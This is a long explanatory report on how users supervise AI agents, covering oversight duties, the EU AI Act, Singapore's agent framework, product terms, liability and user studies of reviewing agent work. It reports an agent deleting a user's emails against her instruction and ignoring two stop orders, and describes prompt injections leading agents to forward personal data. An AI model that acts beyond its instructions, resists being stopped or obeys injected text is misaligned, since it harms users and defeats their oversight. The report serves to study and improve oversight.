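# Can users supervise AI agents? The duties to review, override, report and keep preferences current, and their limits

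## What does supervising an AI agent involve?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, files, email or a command line. Most current agents run on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. A chatbot can answer a question about flights to Lisbon, but an agent can also search the airlines' sites, compare fares, fill in the passenger's details and add the trip to a calendar. Agents make mistakes, some of them serious. The companies that build them (developers) and the organisations that put them to work (deployers) rely on the user, the person who set the task, to catch those mistakes. The user has four duties: to review what the agent proposes and does, to override it when it goes wrong, to report violations, and to keep its instructions and permissions current.

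There is no generally agreed definition of an agent, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Its action-space is the range of things it can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Its autonomy is its freedom to choose its own steps, which depends on its instructions and on how closely a person is involved. An agent that can only read email but plans its own searches has a small action-space and considerable autonomy. One that can pay invoices, but only by following a fixed script, can do more damage but has less autonomy.

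### From a goal to a result

Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a trip to a conference in Lisbon for under $1,200 and to tidy her inbox. The model interprets the request and makes a plan: find the conference dates in her email, check the calendar, search for flights, choose a hotel and sort the messages. It carries out the plan through tool calls, which are single actions an agent takes through a tool, such as running a search, moving a message or submitting a booking form. Each call returns information, such as a list of fares or an error, and the model adjusts the plan in response. If a flight is sold out, for example, it tries another airline. At the end, the agent gives the user the result, usually with a short summary.

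Some products would not finish this job, so the Lisbon traveller may well have to pay for the ticket herself. The *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists purchases and the permanent deletion of email among the things the company's browser agent may never do. In November 2026, United Airlines banned agents from booking its flights, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, CBS News reported in *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

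An agent can go wrong when it turns a goal into a plan or when it carries out that plan. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh call the difference between what a user asks for and what the agent does the "goal-plan-execution gap". In the Lisbon case, the plan might be wrong because the agent took the dates from last year's invitation or read "tidy" as "delete". Or the plan might be sound, but the agent might carry it out badly by booking a non-refundable fare when the user wanted a flexible one.

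An agent's result can look right even when its method is wrong. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the speeds for each fly and then across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the test's tolerance and passed. The researchers discovered only by going through the agent's steps that the answer was "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

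### What the user sees on the way

While an agent works on a request, the user mostly sees permission prompts, a trace and a stop button. A permission prompt lets the user approve or refuse one tool call before it runs. *Safety and approvals*, part of Mistral's documentation for its agent Work, describes a typical version. The agent pauses before any action that creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes something in an outside system, and the user picks Continue, Always allow or Decline.

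"Continue" approves a single action. "Always allow" creates a standing rule, an instruction given in advance to allow, ask about or forbid a kind of action. The scope of that rule varies by product. In a Mistral prompt, it covers one function for the rest of the session. In Anthropic's browser agent, it gives continuing permission for a whole website. In ChatGPT, it can cover all supported future actions through a connected personal account, according to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*. Someone who learned what the button does in one product can therefore grant much broader permission when using it in another.

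The trace is the record of plans, reasoning and actions that an agent shows its user. Mistral's version has a to-do list that the agent ticks off as it works, the model's written reasoning, and an entry for every tool call with its inputs, outputs and status. The user doesn't get a plan to approve beforehand, because the agent starts at once and shows each step as it takes it.

Most of this is common across the industry. In *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 publicly available agent systems and identified six recurring design patterns. These include visible plans and actions, controls for interrupting or taking over, rules that users can write themselves, and a memory that users can inspect and edit. Another is a "watch mode", in which the agent requires direct supervision on sensitive sites such as a bank's.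 The study catalogued interfaces but did not measure how well people use them. Feng and colleagues warn that a person told to watch may still stop paying attention, and that a trace can have too little detail to check or be too long to read.

### The four duties

Review starts before the agent does anything irreversible. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* tells users to check the website and recipient, the dates or item, the price, and the action itself before they confirm. For the Lisbon trip, that means the right airport, the right week and the full fare with baggage. The user has to know her constraints well enough to spot a breach, including those she never typed, such as a dislike of 5 a.m. departures. Once the agent is working, she cannot read everything it does. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a help page for its office agent, advises users not to expect to validate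 every command and to look for patterns, such as files or sites they never mentioned or a task that expands beyond the request. Afterwards, she compares the itinerary with the airline's confirmation and looks through the archive for messages that do not belong there. Practices varied among the software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), who set limits beforehand, followed the work as it happened or checked the result. They supervised more or less closely depending on risk, trust and time pressure.

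Overriding an agent means refusing, interrupting, taking over or undoing what it does. The traveller can decline a fare, stop the inbox job, type her passport number herself, or move archived messages back. She needs to know which actions she can reverse. She can restore an archived email with a click, but she can't take back a non-refundable ticket purchase or a message to the conference organisers. Stopping the agent may also come too late. Mistral does not guarantee that its stop button will halt an action already running, and tells users to treat anything that has reached an outside system as done. A refusal can also be too narrow. If she declines a hotel because it is too far from the venue, the agent may propose another that is just as far away. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools let users distinguish between denying a single action and ruling out an entire approach.

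Reporting means telling someone who can act on the problem, such as the developer, an employer's support desk or a public register. For example, an agent reading a hotel's web page might start to forward a user's itinerary to an address she has never seen. The likely cause is a prompt injection, an instruction an attacker has hidden in content the agent reads. Anthropic asks users to stop the task and report it when Claude changes the subject without reason, tries to reach unexpected resources or requests sensitive information unprompted. The user must recognise the behaviour as a violation rather than a quirk, and know where to report it. IMDA puts part of that burden on deployers, which should give users a human contact in case the agent malfunctions.

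The last duty, keeping preferences current, begins when the task is over. After the Lisbon task, the agent may still have settings that were sensible when she chose them: permission to act on the airline's site, access to the calendar, a remembered budget of $1,200 and a weekly scheduled task to tidy the inbox. Mistral advises users to revisit their permissions periodically, and Anthropic tells them to pause scheduled tasks they no longer need and to check the output of the rest after each run. The user has to know that these settings exist, where they are, and what switching one off does. In ChatGPT, for instance, changing an app's permission does not disconnect the app, which OpenAI describes as a separate step. Some of the preferences that need updating are ones she never entered, because an agent's memory often includes preferences it inferred from earlier conversations.

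### Four levels of human involvement

How much of this work the user must do depends on how the agent is set up. IMDA distinguishes four levels, shown here with the Lisbon task.

| Level | What the person does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Reviews and approves every action | Approves each search, each form and each message moved |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | Approves the booking and changes to the inbox, and may pick the hotel herself |
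| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures | Answers a prompt for a payment above a set amount or a permanent deletion |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, though someone may audit the actions later | Finds the trip booked and the inbox sorted |

Further down the table, the user answers fewer prompts and relies more on checks after the event. Many products let her choose the level. Anthropic's browser agent has a manual mode that asks before each action and a "skip" mode in which nothing checks the agent's actions automatically. In an intermediate automatic mode, the default in one version of the product, Claude screens each action, blocks those it judges unsafe and sometimes asks the user. This mode does not fit neatly into IMDA's scheme, because a model's judgement, rather than a rule, determines when the user hears about a problem.

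One organisation can use several levels at once. Dayos, a business software company in one of IMDA's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the fix. The agent has no role in the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The Lisbon traveller also has to decide how much supervision each task needs, usually by choosing from a drop-down menu without a risk assessment.

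### Why an agent is harder to check than a chatbot's answer

A chatbot's answer can be wrong, but it has no effect until someone acts on it. If a chatbot recommends a flight, the traveller still visits the airline's site, where she can see the 50-minute connection and reconsider. If an agent books the flight for her, she gives up that chance. Passi and Singh describe this as delegating discretion as well as action, because the user hands over both the work and the judgment about how to do it. The agent decides which sites to search, how tight a connection is acceptable and which email senders count as junk, and the user may never learn that these were choices.

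Reading the whole record of an agent's work is seldom practical. Passi and Singh cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, on a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. The answer was two city names, which a user could check more easily by looking them up than by reading the log.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out a conflict in the user's position, since she is both the system's beneficiary and its overseer. She wants the trip booked, but she is also supposed to judge whether each step is accurate and safe, and checking takes up time she hoped to save. Theirs is a position paper that draws on other people's research, but the conflict is evident from the product's purpose. It contributes to two well-known problems, automation bias, which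 is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when it is wrong, and approval fatigue, which is the loss of attention that comes with answering many permission prompts.

Better agents fail less often, as Passi and Singh accept, but long runs of good work make people complacent and make the remaining failures harder to notice.

### What effective oversight requires

When OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it promised users in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that "you're always in control", because the agent asks permission before consequential actions and the user can interrupt it, take over the browser or stop the task. Passi and Singh think this starts at the wrong end. In their account, effective oversight has four conditions:

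- **Knowledge:** the user understands what the agent can and cannot do, and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** she can see and interpret its steps and assumptions as well as its output.
- **Control:** she can direct its work, for example by limiting its tools and data or forbidding a course of action.
- **Timely intervention:** she can pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the agent before errors compound.

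Intervention depends on the other three, even when the stop button works. Suppose the agent has classed the hotel's emails as advertising and is moving them to a bin that empties after 30 days. The trace reads "move 214 messages". To press stop, the traveller has to know that a clean-up of advertising can sweep up booking confirmations, and she has to see which senders are in the batch. Without that knowledge, the line looks unremarkable to her, and if she can't see the senders, she has a general worry but no moment at which to act on it. In either case, she discovers the error at the hotel's front desk, long after the agent has finished.

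Passi and Singh found that developers of the systems they observed put most of their effort into intervention, and sometimes control, leaving less for knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done.

Users also need to be able to stop an agent, even if they understand it and can see what it is doing. In February 2026 Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make AI systems behave as intended, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her personal inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and, as Tom's Hardware reported, added "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting emails anyway. The set-up had worked for weeks in a test inbox, according to Goldman (2026) in *Fortune*, so Yue had learned about the agent under easier conditions. She saw the deletions under way and twice ordered the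 agent to stop, in different words, but it continued. She then ran to the computer running the agent and shut down the processes by hand. The entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

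## Which duties do laws, official guidance and product terms place on users?

The four duties appear in documents that differ widely in legal force. The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on companies that build or use certain AI systems, and exempts private consumers. Singapore's framework for agents is voluntary guidance for organisations. Product terms bind users by contract and matter most for people who use an agent at home.

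### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission explains in its official guidance, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act*, that the Act's existing definitions are broad enough to cover them. The rules on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems. Broadly, these are safety components of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices (listed in Annex I of the Act) and systems for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control (Annex III). An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore usually high-risk, while the agent that books a trip to Lisbon is not.

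A company cannot take its agent out of the high-risk group by adding a human reviewer. In draft guidelines issued in May 2026, the Commission confirmed that a person's involvement "has no effect" on whether a system counts as high-risk, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The reasoning is that a reviewer does not change the system's purpose.

Article 14, which the European Commission publishes online with the 2026 amendments, requires the provider to supply a system in a form that gives its human overseer five abilities, "as appropriate and proportionate". The Act uses "provider" to mean the company that develops a system or puts its name on it.

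| What the overseer must be able to do | Example: a recruiter supervising an agent that ranks applicants |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Knows that it handles career breaks badly, and notices when it rejects everyone from one college |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Keeps in mind her own tendency to accept the ranking |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows whether a score of 80 is a probability or a position in the queue |
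| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Puts a rejected applicant back on the shortlist |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state | Stops a batch of rejection emails and can tell which ones have gone out |

Article 14 does not oblige the recruiter to use these abilities. Article 26 does impose duties, but on the deployer, in this case her employer. The employer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, then the authorities. It must also tell workers and their representatives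 before it uses such a system in the workplace.

The recruiter will do much of this work, but the legal duty stays with the company. If she misses an unfair rejection, she has not breached Article 26, though she may have broken her employer's rules. An employer breaches it by assigning the work to someone who lacks training or the authority to stop the process, even if nothing goes wrong. The maximum fine for a deployer is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

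Article 14 specifies how many people must check a result in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as a face, the deployer may not act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory bodies. High-risk agents put on the market before the relevant date are also exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for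 public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment agent that goes on sale in autumn 2027 could therefore remain exempt from the oversight rules for years if its developer leaves the design largely unchanged.

One duty to prepare staff already applies to every kind of AI system, but the same regulation weakened it. Article 4 used to require providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI in an informed way. It now requires them to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. The stated reason for the change is the burden on companies, particularly small ones.

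Private consumers have no duties as deployers. Recital 13, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes personal, non-professional use from the definition of a deployer. Article 2(10), which remains in the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts people whose use is purely personal from deployers' obligations. If the Lisbon traveller is attending the conference for work, her employer counts as a deployer, or she does if she is self-employed. Because a travel-booking agent is not high-risk, this adds few duties, and the agent's developer does not have to give her the five abilities in Article 14. She is still protected by the Act's ban on harmful manipulation and, since August 2026, by its transparency rules for AI that interacts with people or generates content.

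Parts of Article 14 will also be difficult to enforce. An inspector can check that a stop button works, but can hardly check whether a recruiter was aware of her own automation bias while reviewing an application. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine this awareness requirement and how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for it between providers and deployers. They conclude that the focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an on-screen warning will not remove the time pressure on a recruiter whose employer allows 30 seconds per applicant.

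### Singapore's framework

Singapore's guidance addresses users more directly, but it has no legal force. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's statement on the January launch of IMDA's framework, stresses that humans are "ultimately accountable", though this wording doesn't specify which humans. Version 1.5, which IMDA published that May after comments from more than 60 companies, partly clarifies this by dividing responsibilities among leaders, product teams, security teams and users.

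In IMDA's scheme, a user is anyone who uses an agent's output towards an organisation's goal. Users are responsible for using agents ethically, attending required training, complying with usage policies, and promptly reporting bugs and other problems. Of the four duties, only reporting is on this list by name. Updating old permissions is not on it, and IMDA treats review and override as part of oversight, which the organisation has to design and teach.

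The framework also lists the organisation's duties to users, and this list is longer. It distinguishes two groups of users. People who deal with an agent acting for the organisation, such as a customer-service agent, mainly need information. They should be told that they are talking to an agent, what it may do and decide, how it uses personal data, and whom to contact when it malfunctions. The interface should tell them that it is an agent at the point of interaction, not only in separate documents. Employees who use agents in their own work also need training. They should learn how agents commonly fail, for instance by inventing facts or getting stuck in loops after an error. They should also have a way to report the actions they override, and enough practice to keep the core skills of their jobs.

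IMDA expects organisations to decide which actions require human approval. Its examples include payments, permanent deletions, messages to outsiders and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may set stricter limits, such as requiring approval for any purchase above a certain amount. Approvers must also know the subject. IMDA gives the example of people who build software by describing it to an agent, and who may lack the expertise to review the code. It also recommends that organisations check on their overseers, for example by tracking how often they reject an agent's actions.

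A case study from the accounting firm PwC shows how such a division of duties works. PwC Singapore uses three agents to draft the research and analysis sections of internal reports. The employee who requests a draft must check its accuracy, completeness and methodology before anyone relies on it. A separate "use case owner" is accountable for whether the firm should use the system for this purpose and whether human oversight is in place. The technical team watches for changes in the underlying model, which the firm deliberately does not leave to end users. The employee therefore has a limited review task that matches her expertise.

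The framework is less realistic when it gives double-checking all information from an agent as an example of a responsibility that an organisation might assign to users. A customer who has to verify everything a service agent tells her would do better to look up the answer herself. The framework's own summary also says that continuous human oversight of every agent workflow is impractical at scale.

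No one can sue or fine a company merely for ignoring the framework. But it can become binding indirectly when an employer writes the user's responsibilities into its staff rules, or when a deployer follows IMDA's advice to define each side's obligations in its contract with a supplier.

### Product terms and launch statements

Most people who use an agent outside work have agreed to its developer's terms of service. Under OpenAI's July 2025 terms for US customers, users were to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. That rule suits a chatbot, but an agent may already have sent a message by the time the user has any output to evaluate.

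Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms explicitly made the user responsible for the AI's actions as well as for what she typed. They warned that actions might contain errors or not work as she intended, and told her to confirm their accuracy independently before relying on them. Google's documentation for its Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model, a system for developers that operates a browser, recommended close supervision of important tasks and advised against using the model where no one could correct a serious error. The second recommendation is more useful because a user can follow it without having to spot errors.

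Companies seldom use clauses that require checking to sue a user who fails to check. But if she complains, the company can reply that she agreed to check. Consumer law limits this defence in some places. EU courts, for example, can refuse to apply an unfair term in a consumer contract.

Launch announcements divide responsibility between company and user in the same way, but in friendlier language. In 2025, OpenAI promised that the user is "always in control". It also told users to weigh the risks when deciding what information to give the agent, and to disable connections to other services that a task did not need. It applied its watch mode to certain critical tasks, such as sending email. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting how much oversight it required from users, to make the agent more useful while keeping it safe.

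By 2026, OpenAI's agents no longer needed the user to be present. In April, *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced shared agents for teams that "can keep working even when you're not", within permissions and controls set by the organisation. An employee may therefore supervise an agent whose limits a colleague chose. In September, OpenAI launched dots, personal agents that run continuously. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), published by Android Authority, reported that each runs on a separate cloud computer with a browser and that the user can link it to any of over 4,000 apps.

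OpenAI still promises users control. Its *Introducing dots* has a section headed "You're always in control", which covers safeguards, permissions and approvals. In its safety page, *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), the company promises to "keep important decisions in your hands". The control described there relies more on decisions users make in advance. They give the dot goals, define what it may do on its own and write "Custom Rules", and a separate check runs before the dot acts.

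The user of a dot does not have to start the task. In December 2026, OpenAI extended dots to more subscribers and turned them on by default for its Enterprise customers. Its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gave the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user buys it. The dot notices, reads the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request "once you approve". The user makes the final decision, but the dot has chosen which purchase to look at, which policy applies and when to interrupt her. Her control depends largely on whether the rules she wrote earlier still fit and whether the dot asks her the right few questions, whereas in 2025 "control" mostly meant watching a task she had begun and stepping in.

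### Who bears the loss?

Suppose the agent buys the Lisbon traveller a non-refundable ticket for the wrong week, and she approves it without noticing the date. In the United States, the most relevant statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which the Uniform Law Commission drafted in 1999 and every state except New York has adopted. It allows "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. Under the official commentary, such a program is a tool, and the person who employs it is generally responsible for the results. The airline therefore has a strong case for keeping her money, whether or not she saw the fare.

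The same statute lets a person cancel a transaction if she made an error while dealing with another party's electronic agent and that agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must act promptly and return what she received. The typical case is a shopper who types 11 instead of 1 on a site with no confirmation page. The rule does not fit a mistake by the shopper's own agent. For that, she would have to rely on the general law of mistake in contracts, which is harder to use against a seller who had no reason to suspect an error.

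When an agent harms someone else, arguing that it acted independently is a weak defence. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still raise other defences, including that someone else was at fault. A Canadian tribunal had already rejected a similar argument from a company in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada had deployed the chatbot itself, so the ruling does not settle who is liable when a consumer's own agent makes the mistake.

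The traveller may also try to recover her loss from the developer, but the contract limits how much she can recover. The OpenAI terms that applied in July 2025 capped the company's liability to US customers at the greater of $100 and the amount they had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 of a $1,200 trip, even if she proved the company was at fault.

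European law will soon offer users more protection against some kinds of loss. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim compensation for a defective product without proving negligence, including when the defect destroys or corrupts data they do not use professionally. A European consumer whose agent wiped her personal inbox might have a claim if she could prove a defect and a financial loss. The traveller with the wrong ticket would have no claim under the directive, because it does not cover purely financial harm.

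### Responsibility without control

These rules often leave the loss with the person nearest to the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. Elish traced the pattern through public accounts of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, attention focused more on the operators' errors than on the design that had given them confusing information.

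In 2018 an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, after its safety driver had looked away from the road. US accident investigators gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation produces. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

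Passi and Singh apply Elish's term to people who supervise AI agents. They also call these supervisors "liability sponges", who remain formally accountable while losing sight of how the agent makes its decisions. They recommend that deployers assign oversight only when they also provide the time, training, authority and expertise it requires. Article 26 of the AI Act has nearly the same list but does not mention time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share the work of oversight, most of which now falls on users. In their view, governance frameworks describe what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone can realistically do it at each decision point.

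In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on the use of algorithms by public bodies. He found that the evidence suggested people could not perform the oversight the policies required. He also argued that the policies could make matters worse, because the presence of a human makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and gives its vendor and the agency using it someone to blame. He proposed reversing the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would be able to review that case before the algorithm was adopted.

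Green was writing about governments, whose decisions people cannot opt out of, so his argument does not fully apply to a traveller who chooses to use an agent. It applies more strongly to an employee whose company has switched one on for her. The AI Act partly addresses his argument, since having a human reviewer does not exempt a system from the high-risk rules. But Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and a provider could satisfy much of the article with a good manual and a working stop button.

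There is still a reasonable case for holding the user responsible. She chose to delegate the task, she gains the time it saves, and only she knows that she hates 5 a.m. departures. The airline did nothing wrong and cannot see her instructions. If users could cancel whatever their agents bought, sellers would refuse to deal with agents, and users would have less reason to set sensible limits. Similarly, the law has long held employers responsible to outsiders for what their staff do at work.

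This argument is persuasive in a dispute between the traveller and the airline. It is weaker between the traveller and the developer, because the developer also profits from the delegation, designed the confirmation screen and can see the same failure across thousands of customers. Who bears the final loss should depend on who could have prevented it. If the screen clearly showed the wrong date and she pressed Continue, much of the responsibility is hers. But if a hidden instruction on a hotel's website made the agent forward her passport details while the trace showed "checking availability", a clause telling her to supervise the agent would make her bear the loss from something she had no way to see.

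## Can users tell from an agent's explanations whether its work is right?

The duty to review assumes that users can tell whether an agent's work is right by looking at it. In the experiments below, people who checked an agent's finished work missed between about a third and three-fifths of its errors. Some were given a record too long to read, and others trusted a summary that left the error out or a method that looked sensible. The reasons an agent gives for its actions are also not always the ones that produced them.

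### Checking a web agent's answers

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. Users can edit the agent's plan before work starts and take over the browser at any point, and the agent asks for approval before irreversible actions. Its trace lists the plan, each action and a summary of each group of actions, alongside screenshots.

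In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once, with all these controls available. Person and agent together failed in 1 of 9 attempts to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, 5 of 10 attempts to collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe site, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate what a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical trouble.

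The mistakes were small. In the failed pizza order, the participant had added two side dishes and believed the log, which listed three items in the basket when there were only two. On the recipe site, the agent usually failed to scroll down to the appetiser section, although its heading was visible. In six attempts at the aquarium task, the agent could not find the youth price, so it estimated one. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two people in the study realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

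These figures combine two problems, because a user may notice an error and still fail to get the agent to fix it. The second study tested only whether participants noticed errors. They returned to a finished task and judged whether the answer was correct, but could also reply that they had too little information. They received three kinds of summary, each with links to marked-up screenshots, with the full trace also available.

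| Display | What it shows | Judged correctly when the answer was wrong | Judged correctly when the answer was right | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps, in order | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Citation | The answer and its justification in prose, with links to the evidence | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Specification | A checklist of what the answer must satisfy, and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

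The specification looks best, but the evidence for that ranking is weak. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of just 23 judgments. Each display also had its own questions, so the specification's questions may have been easier.

Six of the 12 participants accepted a wrong answer and said the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it can show that the agent visited the right site and opened the right page, but not whether it read the page correctly. The mere presence of evidence also reassured four participants, and some did not open all the screenshots.

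For the third study, the researchers combined the checklist with the full trace. Users could click on a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the new interface for four and the ordinary trace for the other four.

Participants' judgments were correct 73% of the time with the ordinary trace (35 of 48) and 77% with the new interface (37 of 48). The paper's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the small gain came from two correct answers that they rejected only with the ordinary trace. When they caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. When they missed one, they were more confident with the new interface, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 3.6.

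### How much the numbers can bear

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report these differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results, with a correction for small samples. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

People who found an error did so an average of 41 seconds faster with the new interface than with the old one (g = -0.65), and individual times typically varied by about a minute. If times follow a bell curve, about three-quarters of those who found an error with the new interface would be faster than the average with the old one. The difference in accuracy was too small to notice in use (g = 0.18). People who missed an error were more confident with the new interface (g = 0.85). If confidence also follows a bell curve, about four-fifths of them would be more confident than the average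 person who missed an error with the old interface.

With only 12 participants, these estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saving runs from -1.54 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with anything from a very large saving to a slight delay. The interval for accuracy runs from -0.52 to 0.94, which allows for a substantial benefit or a moderate harm, and the interval for confidence runs from almost zero to 1.88. A sample this small can reveal how reviewers go wrong, and a bad reason that half a dozen people give independently is worth a designer's attention, but the sample can't establish how often users in general make that mistake.

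Ordinary users would probably catch fewer errors. The participants knew their job was to judge the answers, and many repeated the task themselves in a browser, which few people would do for a routine errand. The researchers also wrote the highlights and checklists by hand, while a product would have to generate them.

The checklist may have caused some of the misplaced confidence. Its contents came from the agent's own reasoning, so if the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the user saw a green tick beside it. In the Lisbon example, an agent that took the conference dates from last year's invitation would show the traveller a tick beside "flight matches conference dates". Without the tick, she might look up the dates herself.

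### The dilemma of detail

To catch execution errors, a user needs to know details such as whether the agent stopped scrolling halfway down the page or made up a price. The full trace may contain that information, but participants found it verbose and repetitive. Most also wanted to do something else while the agent worked, so they would come back to a long log of events they had not followed. One said it was hard to go back after missing the point at which something happened.

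A summary is shorter because it leaves out detail, including the detail in which many errors occur. "Searched the recipe site for tuna appetisers" is accurate even if the agent read only part of the page. The summary mostly describes the plan, which is often sound. The reader recognises the steps she would have taken herself and concludes that the agent carried them out properly. A short account can therefore be more persuasive than a long one, because it contains fewer details that she might doubt.

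A trace of any length also seldom shows what the agent could have done differently, such as opening a better source or interpreting the request another way. One participant in the third study could check individual facts but could not tell whether the search was complete. Other participants liked the list of assumptions for this reason. For example, the aquarium's prices varied by day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted the calculation to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price.

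An agent could ask about every such choice, but answering the questions would soon take longer than the task. Listing the assumptions afterwards is a reasonable compromise if the important ones come first. The Lisbon traveller would learn more from "I assumed you have no checked baggage and can leave before the closing session" than from an accurate description of 40 clicks.

No display can fully show whether an agent's work is right, because users change their minds about what they want. Several participants changed their request after seeing what was available, and one accepted five recipes out of six as good enough. Users would still have to do some reviewing even if the agent made no mistakes, because only they can decide whether they still want the result.

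### Why running tests did not amount to checking

Computer code ought to be easier to review than a web search, because the user can run it and see what happens. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python, a common programming language. Each had six short tasks to complete with a coding agent, two in each of three conditions:

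- **Correct code:** the agent's program met all the requirements.
- **Silent defect:** the program broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks.
- **Visible failure:** the program failed the checks, and a comment pointed to the problem.

Participants could read and edit the code, try it with their own inputs and question the agent. They could hand in the work only after it passed the checks, but the researchers told them beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code was right.

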